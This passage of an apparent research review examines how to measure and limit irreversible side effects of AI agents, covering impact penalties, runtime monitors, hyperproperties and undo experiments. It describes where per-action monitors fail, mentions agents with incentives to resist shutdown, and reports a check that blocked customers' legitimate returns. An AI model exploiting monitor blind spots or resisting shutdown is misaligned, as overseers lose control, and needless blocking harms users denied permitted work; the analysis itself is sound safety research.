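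A running sum therefore never understates the total loss in such a world, so a designer can limit the total by capping the sum. A ceiling on each step doesn't limit the total. For worlds too large to examine in full, Krakovna and colleagues suggest averaging over a set of representative states. Suppose there are 1,000 such states, each requiring a different file, and every action permanently deletes nine of the files. Each action loses 0.009, which is under a ceiling of 0.01, but after 100 actions the agent has lost 0.9 of the states. A cumulative limit of 0.1 would block the twelfth action, which would bring the sum to 0.108. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports the same contrast for money in a simulated fleet of purchasing agents, where caps on single purchases allowed an overrun in all 300 runs and a running balance allowed none.

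Lowering the ceiling to zero would also work. A step has zero loss exactly when the agent can return to the state before it, provided that γᵣ is 1, nothing depends on chance, and the average covers all states. Under those conditions, a ceiling of zero is the exact per-action check, for which the chain proof holds. But it also rules out any task that needs an irreversible step, such as Krakovna and colleagues' example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With any ceiling above zero, small losses can accumulate.

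With discounting, losses accumulate even if the agent can undo every step. Suppose the discount factor γᵣ is 0.99 and each action takes one step to undo. The first action lowers the reachability of the starting state from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 0.01, and no later action lowers it by more than that. After 100 actions, reachability is about 0.37, so the total loss for that state is about 0.63, although the agent can still get back in 100 steps.

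Discounting can also make the running sum far too high. When an agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each step takes it slightly further from some states, and the next step brings it closer to them again. The sum counts only the losses, so it keeps rising even though the agent keeps returning to where it started. A system that stores the starting state can avoid this by calculating L directly.

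The choice of which states to average over matters as much as the limit. If the average covers every combination of 100 intact and broken vases, breaking the first vase puts half of the combinations out of reach, breaking the second a further quarter, and breaking the seventh less than 1%. Under a per-step ceiling of 0.01, the robot could not break the first vase, but if six were already broken, it could break all the others. A running sum would also hardly rise after the sixth vase, so a cumulative limit would have to take effect before then.

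In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) describe a measure that adds up more evenly. They train a model on records of random behaviour to give each state a score that tends to rise over time, and they use the difference between two states' scores to measure how irreversible the change from one to the other is. The differences along a trajectory add up exactly to the difference between its first and last states, and a hundred broken vases score about a hundred times as much as one. But a difference of zero doesn't prove that a change is reversible, since two states can have the same score even if no path connects them. The method also has no baseline to filter out what others do, so it would count the diner's meal against the agent.

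### Losses that no single step shows

The inequality no longer holds when the world changes by itself. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a document and the system purges deleted files after thirty days. With γᵣ at 1, the deletion has zero loss, because the agent can still restore the file. On the day of the purge, the document disappears whether or not the agent acts that day, so the baseline lacks it too and the loss is again zero. The losses sum to zero, but the document is gone. Comparing with a baseline in which the agent never acted would show the loss, because the document would still exist.

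Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is the inaction rollout, which predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. They compare the rollout that follows the agent's action with the one that follows inaction at that step. For each state *s*, the reachability in the formula gives way to an average over the predicted future,

RV_s(x) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥0} γᵏ R(xₖ; s),

where xₖ is the state after *k* steps of doing nothing from *x*, and γ is a second discount factor. In the case of the deleted document, let one step last a day and γ be 0.99. Any state that needs the document stays reachable for thirty steps and then becomes unreachable, so the deletion now has a loss of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, for each such state.

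The result depends heavily on the length of a step. If a step lasts a minute, the purge is 43,200 steps away and the discounted loss is practically zero. A rollout that looks ahead a fixed number of steps also misses anything that happens after those steps.

With rollouts, an agent also gets no credit for repairs. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Similarly, an agent that restores the deleted document a day later still has 0.74 on its running sum.

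If the baseline were inaction from the start, the measured loss would fall again once the agent closed the door or restored the document. But the same baseline led the agent in the gridworld to put the vase back on the belt. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up to Krakovna and colleagues' work, proposes keeping this baseline and preventing such reversals by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward may outweigh harm done after completion, that many tasks have no distinct state of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that a good baseline would let an agent undo the steps it took to complete its task but not the results, and that no existing baseline does this.

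These difficulties arise when an agent tries to lower its own penalty. A monitor that only measures loss does not create this incentive, as long as the agent neither learns from the score nor plans around it. The monitor must still estimate what the world would be like if the agent had never acted, which becomes harder as the task goes on and as people respond to the agent's work.

Doing nothing may not even be safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving a database could delete the records with no measured loss, if stopping at that point would also lose them.

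Rollouts can also overstate a loss. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent jumps, the rollout does not let it prepare to land. Similarly, taking a service offline for a two-minute update would count as shutting it down for good, because the rollout leaves out the restart. Basing the prediction on the agent's actual plan would solve this, but the score would then depend on whether the agent carries out that plan. More generally, a step-by-step comparison can miss effects that another process produces later.

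### Counting goals instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who introduced the baseline of inaction at the last step, measure an agent's ability to achieve various goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for goals the agent might have had. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect, with later rewards discounted, after taking action *a* in state *s*. The attainable utility penalty is

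Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |,

where ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this by the agent's total ability under inaction, Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅), and subtract a multiple of the result from the task's reward.

The absolute-value bars in the formula make gains in ability count as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not count this gain. In five gridworlds, the only version that passed every test compared each action with doing nothing at the last step, used rollouts and penalized gains. The version that counted only losses failed the shutdown test, and the version that compared against doing nothing from the start put a rescued vase back on its belt. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one world as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect.

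Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but this doesn't show that counting goals is better than counting states. Turner and colleagues tested it against a baseline of doing nothing from the start and counted only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests with the design choices they made for their own method.

The same inequality holds for attainable utility before the division, in a world where nothing else changes, because the absolute changes at each step add up to at least the absolute change overall. Dividing by the agent's current ability can break the inequality for gains. If each of 100 steps increases the agent's ability by 1% of its current level, the scores add up to 1.00, but the ability grows to 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times its original level, which is a gain of 1.70 on the same scale. A cumulative limit on gradually acquired power therefore needs a fixed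 scale, such as the agent's ability at the start.

Stuart Armstrong has raised the further objection that an agent under these penalties is time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. The penalties depend on what the agent could achieve by making the best use of its available actions, so it can reduce its later penalties by giving up an ability, even one it would never use. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) traces the problem to this optimisation over the agent's own actions, not to the baseline, which moves at every step. A penalty without that optimisation is an ordinary reward function of the states involved, and gives the agent no such reason to restrict itself, even if the baseline moves.

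One reply is to treat the restriction as a feature of the state. The agent then has one fixed reward function and is formally consistent. Armstrong finds that this changes little in practice, because the agent can still put itself into a state where some of its actions no longer work. Another reply is that some such restrictions are welcome, since an agent that gives up broad powers to do a narrow job may be safer. Including the restriction in the state does help with a running sum. If nothing else changes, giving up an ability is then a measured loss, and the sum still covers the total.

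### From gridworlds to language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says these measures have had limited use outside simple worlds because they require observable states, and advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely. Calculating relative reachability exactly also requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other state, which is infeasible for a company's file system.

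*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a version of attainable utility that uses the agent's beliefs about the state instead of the state itself. It compares the expected value of each auxiliary goal under those beliefs before and after a step. Nayebi intends the framework for language-model assistants, among other systems, but the contribution is theoretical. The measure is only as accurate as the agent's beliefs. If an agent wrongly believes that a backup exists, deleting the original will appear to cause almost no loss.

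*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests a method derived from attainable utility on language-model agents. The method replaces the Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models, and penalises an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, which keeps the average violation rate close to a chosen target. In a text-based game, the violation rate was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with it, for a target of 10%.

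The guarantee applies to the average rate of violations, not the total. At a rate of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions commits about ten violations, and if each destroys an irreplaceable file, the loss grows for as long as the agent keeps working. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Each comparison also starts from the current state, so the baseline already includes losses from earlier steps.

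Other tests of language-model agents define side effects differently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, in which 11 models caused "collateral damage" in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The term covers actions the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. The benchmark does not measure lost options, so an agent could pass it even if a series of authorised deletions left the user without a backup.

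## Rules that no check of single actions can enforce

A cumulative limit applies to a whole sequence of actions, so a check of only the proposed action can't enforce it. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce given what it observes, and the same reasoning applies to rules about reversibility.

### What a monitor of one run can stop

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows only the steps so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions that a rule must meet if a monitor of this kind is to enforce it:

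- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no continuation can make the run acceptable again.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. This is the technical term for any rule that some bad thing must never happen, provided a finite beginning of the run is enough to show that it has. "Never delete the last copy of a document" is a safety property, because the record up to the deletion shows the violation. "The agent eventually puts back every file it moves" is not, because the agent may still put a file back however long it has been away. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

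Adding a deadline to a rule makes it a safety property, but not always an enforceable one. If the agent has to restore every file within 24 hours, any violation will show up in a finite record. But the monitor can only halt the agent, and time keeps running after it does. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. It also applies to undo windows, because the system can still purge a file that the agent deleted before it was halted. A monitor that could take actions itself, such as restoring the file the day before the purge, could enforce more rules than one that can only halt the agent.

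### What a check without memory misses

A monitor needs memory to enforce many safety properties. Schneider discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, a monitor needs a single bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file. A check with no memory has to treat the same message the same way every time, so it must either block messages that the rule allows or let through messages that the rule forbids.

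Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranks monitors by how much of the past they record, from the complete history in order down to nothing. Fong proves that one monitor can enforce strictly more rules than another if it can tell apart every pair of histories that the other can, and some that the other can't.

Some monitors fall between the two extremes and record which actions have occurred, but not their order or number. Such a monitor can stop a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's. It can't enforce the rule "delete the original only if the backup is newer than the last edit", because its record of one edit and one backup is the same whichever came first. It also can't count purchases, since its record is the same for one purchase as for three identical ones.

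These results assume a fixed description of each action. Fong points out that if every action came with its position in the sequence, a monitor that kept only the set of past actions could enforce every rule that a monitor with the full history can. If every purchase request included the amount already spent that day, a check with no memory could enforce a daily limit.

A per-action check doesn't need a record of past actions if the current state shows their relevant effects. For example, it can block the deletion of a document's last copy by checking whether another copy exists. A perfect per-action check fails only on rules that depend on information missing from both the proposed action and the state it reads.

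### When every step complies but the whole does not

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in business software. It defines a compositional policy violation as a run in which every step complies with its own rule but the run as a whole breaks a rule that governs it. Nobody in the paper's examples is trying to get around a rule. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often such violations occur. Three of the paper's four authors work for runctrl.ai, a company in this business.

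| Type | Example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold laundering | An insurer refers applicants with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. Losses of $210,000 pass the check. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, and the system issues an automatic quote for an account with losses of $285,000. | Check the total again before the quote |
| Cumulative sum violation | A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90, a total of $270. | Add a check on the daily total |
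| Authority creep | An application with three or more exceptions to the guidelines needs escalation. Successive steps correct, merge or reclassify exceptions until only one of four remains. | Recount from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Each summary of an application is faithful to the one before, but only one of five important facts reaches the reviewer, who approves. | Decide again from the original application |

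Kurady and colleagues conclude that step-level checks would miss these violations however accurate they were. That is true of checks as they define them, where each has only the information and the rule for its own step. But the original check came too early, and the insurance quote is itself an action. A per-action check that read the current total of $285,000 and applied the referral rule would stop the quote. They answer that a check which applies another step's rule is no longer local, and that when several quantities become final at different times, no single point in the run is late enough to check them all. The first point is a matter of definition, and the second is a reason to check before every commitment instead of once.

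The purchases are a clearer case because a $90 order doesn't show that the agent has already spent $180. Somebody has to keep a running total and make it available to the check.

Kurady and colleagues also say that no single action is to blame for these violations. But a monitor that has the history can identify the step that crossed the limit. The third purchase takes the day's total from $180 to $270, and blocking it would have kept the agent within the rule. The same is true of safety properties in general. If some finite beginning of a run contains a violation, the shortest such beginning ends with the step to block. Similarly, a trajectory that ends irreversibly has a first irreversible step.

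The claim is right that the crossing step can depend on the order of events. Suppose an application has four exceptions and two steps each remove one. Whichever step runs first leaves three, which is still enough for escalation, and whichever runs second leaves two, which isn't. If the steps swap places, the other one crosses the line. Similarly, if a document has two copies, whichever deletion comes second destroys the last one. The crossing step is therefore the right one to block, but it is a poor guide to what is to blame or what needs repair. Redesigning only the component that happened to run last would leave the other able to cross the line.

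A monitor of the whole run also depends on what the run preserves. Kurady and colleagues point out that if a step erases the exceptions it removes instead of marking them, no later recount can recover them. If the rule calls for judgement, such as whether an exception is important, the monitor needs its own judge, and a second language model may make the same mistake as the first. Deciding again from the original application can take almost as much work as handling the case without automation.

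### Rules about pairs of runs

Even a monitor that remembers everything in a run can't enforce some rules. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of all its possible runs. They call a rule about which individual runs are acceptable a trace property, and a rule about which sets of runs are acceptable a hyperproperty. One of their examples of a hyperproperty is the rule that a system's average response time over all its runs must not exceed one second. A single slow run doesn't by itself break this rule, because other runs may be fast enough to bring the average down.

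*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. In its main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and permits it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also see why the user is busy, but it doesn't have permission to let those reasons affect what it discloses.

Suppose an assistant schedules a meeting in two runs, and the user is free at the same times in both. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same period is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on the private reason, and a recipient who knew the pattern could learn something about the interview.

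For any two runs *t* and *t*′, the rule is:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

Here low is the request and other inputs that aren't sensitive, and hi is the sensitive context. D selects the part of that context the agent may use, here the free and busy times. obs is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. Two runs that agree on everything the agent may use must agree on every feature of the disclosure that matters to the policy.

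Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm about this rule, cannot detect any violation of it. A system that could produce only one run would satisfy the rule, because there would be no other run to compare it with. Every single run is therefore compliant by itself, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

The theorem holds however capable the monitor is, and it also applies to a person who approves each message before the assistant sends it. This matters for irreversible harm because nobody can undo a disclosure, and the usual safeguard is to have a person approve it.

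But the theorem relies on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant's written reasoning said it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. Most people would consider an alarm justified, but it would still count as false, because the rule concerns only pairs of runs. So a single run can still give useful grounds for suspicion, even though the theorem shows that it can't establish with certainty that the rule was broken.

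Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect such violations: accepting some false alarms, auditing the agent afterwards on cases that differ only in the private reason, or comparing runs during operation. If the agent's choices are partly random, comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, since leaking and non-leaking agents can produce the same finite sample. Designers can also prevent the problem by having the assistant write its proposal from the free and busy times alone. The reasons then can't influence the proposal, though the assistant also can't use them for legitimate purposes.

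They also gave versions of the calendar case to nine language models. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything and the other blocked an action in three of 30 trials. When the models could compare both runs, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

Comparing runs works only if someone has decided which differences matter. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, their first analysis seemed to show a leak. They then read the outputs and found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that their program had counted a word that happened to differ. After correcting this, they found no leak in 80 trials.

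Other disclosure rules can be checked on a single run. A limit on the total amount an agent reveals during a task is a safety property, and a guard that keeps a running total can enforce it.

### Why the log cannot show that a way back exists

The rule "a way back always exists" differs from all of these. It concerns what the agent could do next, which may be something it never does. Computer scientists write it in branching-time logic, which treats the future as a tree of possibilities, as

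AG EF *s*₀.

AG means "at every point of every possible run", and EF means "at least one continuation eventually reaches". The formula therefore requires that some continuation lead back to the starting state *s*₀ from wherever the agent may end up. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives two examples of properties that describe a branching future instead of a single sequence of events: that a system can recover from any fault, and that it can return to its initial state. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, contrasts being able to return with the requirement that every run actually return. An agent that finishes its work and leaves the result in place fails that requirement, but it may still be able to return.

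In a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Mike Gordon proves that no formula of linear-time logic, which describes single runs, can express this kind of possibility. The proof compares two systems. The first can stay in its present state, where some fact P is false, or move to a state where P is true and remain there. The second starts in the same state and can only stay there. Every run of the second system is also a run of the first, so any formula that is true of all the first system's runs is true of all the second's. Yet "it is always possible to reach a state where P is true" holds for the first system and not for the second.

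The same thing can happen with real logs. Suppose two companies' agents each delete a draft and carry on with other work, without trying to restore anything. Only one company has a backup that its agent could restore, but the two logs may be identical. A log of a successful restoration would prove that the draft was recoverable at that moment, but no number of logs without one would prove that it wasn't.

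Unlike a safety property, reversibility can also be lost when a company adds a monitor. Schneider notes that ruling out additional runs never violates a safety property, so a company can add a second monitor without undermining the first. But ruling out runs can remove the only way to undo an action. For example, a security monitor that blocks all transfers out of an archive prevents an agent from undoing a move into the archive that the reversibility check allowed. A reversibility check therefore has to account for what other monitors will block.

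To judge whether the agent can still return to an acceptable state, a monitor needs an accurate model of which actions are available in each state and what they do. With this model, it can find every state from which an acceptable state is reachable and refuse any action that might lead outside this set. Staying inside the set is a safety property, and a per-action check can enforce it, provided that the check reads the state correctly and only the agent's actions change the state. Without such a model, a monitor can't establish reversibility even from a complete log.

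A mistake in the model, such as including a backup that no longer exists, carries over to the verdict, and the agent's log may not show it.

A monitor that tests AG EF gets weak assurance even from a correct model, because the formula requires only that a return be possible. To test whether a return is guaranteed, the monitor needs a model that separates the agent's choices from everyone else's.

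### Agents that are safe only alone

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a company can't replace monitoring a whole group of agents with testing each one separately before they work together. They call an agent safe if it never asks to run a program from a specified dangerous class. This definition isn't about reversibility, but their argument doesn't depend on the type of harm.

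The proof uses two kinds of simple agent, senders and receivers, and gives each agent a number. A sender sends its number and stops. A receiver asks to run a dangerous program if it receives its own number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, but a sender and a receiver with the same number are unsafe together.

So no list of approved agents can be exactly right, meaning that two agents are safe together if and only if both are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. But then the list includes sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together. A company could still use a cautious list that left out all the receivers, but it would reject many harmless combinations.

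The same problem arises with reversible actions. For example, one agent might be allowed to delete local files that also exist in an archive, and another to delete archived files that also exist locally. Each can undo all its deletions when tested alone, but together they may delete both copies of a file.

Monitors that each follow one agent have a similar weakness. Franco and Gershenson show that two such monitors can judge every request correctly and still let the agents together do something that neither monitor would have allowed. The monitors lack information, not computing power. A monitor that reads every agent's context removes this part of the problem by treating the group as one larger agent.

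That larger agent is harder to check. If each of *n* agents can be in *N* situations, the group can be in up to *N*ⁿ, so three agents with 1,000 situations each have up to a billion combinations. The agents may also belong to different companies, each with its own monitor, in which case possibly nobody can read all their contexts.

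## Experiments on undoing what agents have done

A check that allows an action because an undo exists relies on the undo working when somebody needs it. By then, colleagues may have changed the same files, or a payment service may have stopped responding. Experimenters can test whether it will work by introducing changes like these after the action and then running the undo.

### Restoring a file that a colleague has edited

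Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. A program made one edit to represent the agent's and, in some trials, a second to represent a colleague's. It then tried to remove the agent's edit in one of three ways. The simplest was to restore a snapshot, a copy of the whole file saved before the agent's edit. A guarded version did this only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version to try to remove the agent's changes while keeping the colleague's.

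They combined these methods with four files and four scenarios, for a total of 48 observations. In each of the three scenarios below, the result was the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Snapshot | Guarded snapshot | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
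| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

In the fourth scenario, the program could not save a copy beforehand, so it treated the edit as irreversible and did not make it.

The snapshot therefore erased the colleague's work in all eight trials that included any. It also brought back the original text every time, so it never failed by the standard of exact restoration. The guard protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in the file, so an edit that the agent could at first undo alone now needed a person to sort it out.

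The procedures follow fixed rules, and the four files differed only in character encoding and line endings. The result of eight out of eight shows what restoring a snapshot does to later edits, but not how often agents and colleagues edit the same file.

### Undo commands that restore too little or too much

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for the version-control program Git and the small database SQLite. They tried 16 scenarios with two sets of data each, and when they repeated the whole experiment, they got the same results.

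Their registry, a list of draft labels for 536 tools, labels a Git commit as restorable (R1). A commit records a new version of a project on a branch, and the documented command for undoing it is a soft reset. The reset worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the branch, the files and the list of changes waiting to be recorded, but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. A new commit made from that state would be an ordinary commit instead of a merge.

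The same command went wrong in another way when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The command moves the branch back one commit from the latest, so it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the reset.

In the database, the way to undo creating a table is to remove it. If somebody has added a row in the meantime, removing the table deletes the row too. This happened in both trials. Afterwards the database matched its starting state exactly, so a test that compares the two states would count the undo as a success.

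Changing the baseline does not fully solve this. If the agent had never created the table, the colleague could not have added the row to it, but would presumably have stored the data somewhere else. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of an undo should measure separately whether the undo removed the mistake and whether it kept the legitimate work that followed.

Labels can also overstate how irreversible an action is. The registry rates the tool that changes database rows as irreversible (R4) because each change takes effect at once, and the database's own rollback command cannot undo it afterward. But if the program had saved the old value, it could write it back as long as the row still held the agent's value. This restored the row in all four trials in which nobody else had changed it. In the two trials where somebody had, the program left the newer value in place.

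Waghmare and Sufi tested whether text typed into a web page came back after they closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's command. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. When the page saved every keystroke locally, the text came back in all three. They controlled Safari through its desktop menus and ran the other two without a visible window, so the browser itself may not explain why Safari's result differed.

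These results help explain why the reviewer agreed with only about half of the draft labels. The reviewer kept 30 of the 34 "irreversible" labels in the sample, but only one of the 31 "restorable" labels. The reviewer changed 15 of the remaining "restorable" labels to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Mistaken "restorable" labels matter most because they let an agent change something without asking. The ratings can't show which labels are wrong, but the Git trials are direct evidence that at least one "restorable" label needs a condition.

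### Undoing a whole task with a saga

An agent's task usually involves several systems, and no single snapshot covers an airline, a hotel and a railway. The saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987, deals with this by pairing each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If all the steps succeed, the system runs *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and stops. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

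*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁,

which compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to groups of language-model agents. Its example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight, and the agents replan that part of the trip.

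Chang and Geng describe the outcome as either a completed task or a coherent return to the original state. In their own example, though, cancelling the flight costs a fee, so the original state is not fully restored.

Each step of a saga also takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can see and use its results before the whole task is done. Databases normally prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes until it ends, but doing so across separate companies would make them wait for one another. Sagas lack that protection, so a compensating step can destroy work that others have done in the meantime. The natural way to undo creating a table is to remove it, and in Waghmare and Sufi's trials this deleted the colleague's row.

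Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning more than undoing. They gave four language models scheduling problems in which something changes partway through. In one, a driver is collecting wedding guests from an airport when an accident triples travel times to and from it. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had the driver setting off for the airport just after one o'clock, although he had already reached it by 12:40 under the original schedule. An agent that loses track of completed steps can't choose the right compensating steps, so SagaLLM keeps a record of completed actions outside the model, where later planning can't alter it.

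The evaluation compares the resulting schedules case by case and reports no rate of successful recovery. The experiments involved only schedules, so no compensating step had to cancel an actual booking.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses undo to repair faults in cloud services. As Kang and colleagues describe the system, it splits a repair into bounded transactions and records the actions in each. A measure of severity determines whether to keep the result, and if not, an "undo agent" reverses the recorded actions. Chen and colleagues report that the system's success rate on two sets of simulated faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This suggests that agents solve more problems when they can back out of a failed attempt. But the rate measures whether faults were repaired, so a repair could count as a success even if an earlier attempt had lost some data.

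### When the agent does not know what happened

A saga works only if the system has an accurate record of which steps took effect. Suppose an agent uses a payment service to renew a $1,200 subscription. The service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell this apart from a payment that never went through. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes the payment failed, it won't include a refund if it later has to undo its work.

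*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents handle such faults correctly. It ran each task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, and counted recovery only when the agent had completed the task in the normal run. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that can't do the task at all. The main experiment used two small open models, 12 tasks and three recovery methods, with 2,880 pairs of runs in total.

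The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the program simply retried the call, it duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, together recovered in only 21.5% of cases with simple retries.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. When the connection failed before anything had changed, the same two models recovered 78.4% of the time, because trying again was harmless. Recovery was hardest when the fault struck partway through a change. In four tasks where this could happen, simple retries and two more elaborate methods never led to recovery. A method that first checked whether the change had taken effect recovered 25.9% of the time, all in one task, a software deployment that the agent could inspect. In another task, an interrupted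 Git command left behind a lock file that nothing removed, so further commands failed. In a third, the agent couldn't see the parts of a file that it had already uploaded.

The most effective remedy was a change to the tools. A program can attach a key to each request, and a server that receives the same key twice carries out the request only once. Only three of the 12 services originally supported such keys, and the two newer models recovered 33.2% of the time when using them. After Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97.2% and no duplicates occurred. This fits Zhai and colleagues' theoretical result that better planning can't overcome what the available tools do.

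With only 12 tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between faults before and after the change is 57 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 to 85. *UndoBench* also mainly measures whether an agent can avoid making things worse after a fault, and involves little undoing. Sah and colleagues left out snapshots because nobody can take one of a remote payment service, and sagas because their agents had no list of compensating steps. They did not test what happens when a fault occurs during compensation.

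Restoring the agent's own memory can create the same uncertainty. Developers often save checkpoints of an agent so that it can resume after a crash. According to research described in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, an agent restored to a point before a payment may pay again, even if the restoration is exact, because its memory contains no record of the payment. Restoring a checkpoint may also bring back a permission that was meant to lapse.

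### Refusing actions without a known undo

Before each action, Kang and colleagues' *POLAR* looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and blocks the action if it finds none that scores high enough. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. For each of the 18 combinations of model and company, they attempted 150 runs with the check and 150 without it.

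The check raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. For the shop, scores fell with five of the six models. A simpler check based on a list of compensating steps, which Kang and colleagues adapted from SagaLLM, raised the score in seven combinations.

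The losses in the shop probably come from blocking things that customers wanted. The tools that *POLAR* blocked most often there handled returns, exchanges and cancellations. In the prepared model of the shop, these tools have outside effects that nobody can undo, so the program refused them. But a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes doesn't need the return to be reversible, so permitting only reversible actions can stop an agent from doing what the customer asked.

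It is also unclear whether searching for an undo path caused the gains. In another test with one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so the program blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Each version had its own comparison runs, and the margins of error overlap, so the two did about equally well. A weak agent may score better on these tasks when something stops it from making changes.

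No trial ran any of the undo sequences, so the score does not depend on whether the program correctly identified a way to undo an action. Kang and colleagues also had no independent judgement of which blocked actions would have caused harm, so they could not tell from the 1,745 refusals they examined how much harm the check prevented.

### Undoing only what conflicts with a new request

Zhai and colleagues propose that when a user changes a request halfway through a task, the agent should keep as much finished work as possible instead of undoing everything and starting again. Their program checks the completed actions in order for the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for whatever was done after that point where it can, and lets the agent continue from there.

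Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, returning to this point removes the conflicting action with the least undoing. A later point would leave that action in place, while an earlier one would discard more work and require at least as much compensation. One assumption is that exactly reversible actions never conflict with the new request. This is doubtful, since an agent may have drafted a budget for a venue that the user no longer wants. The draft is easy to delete, but the rule would not select it as the place to start again.

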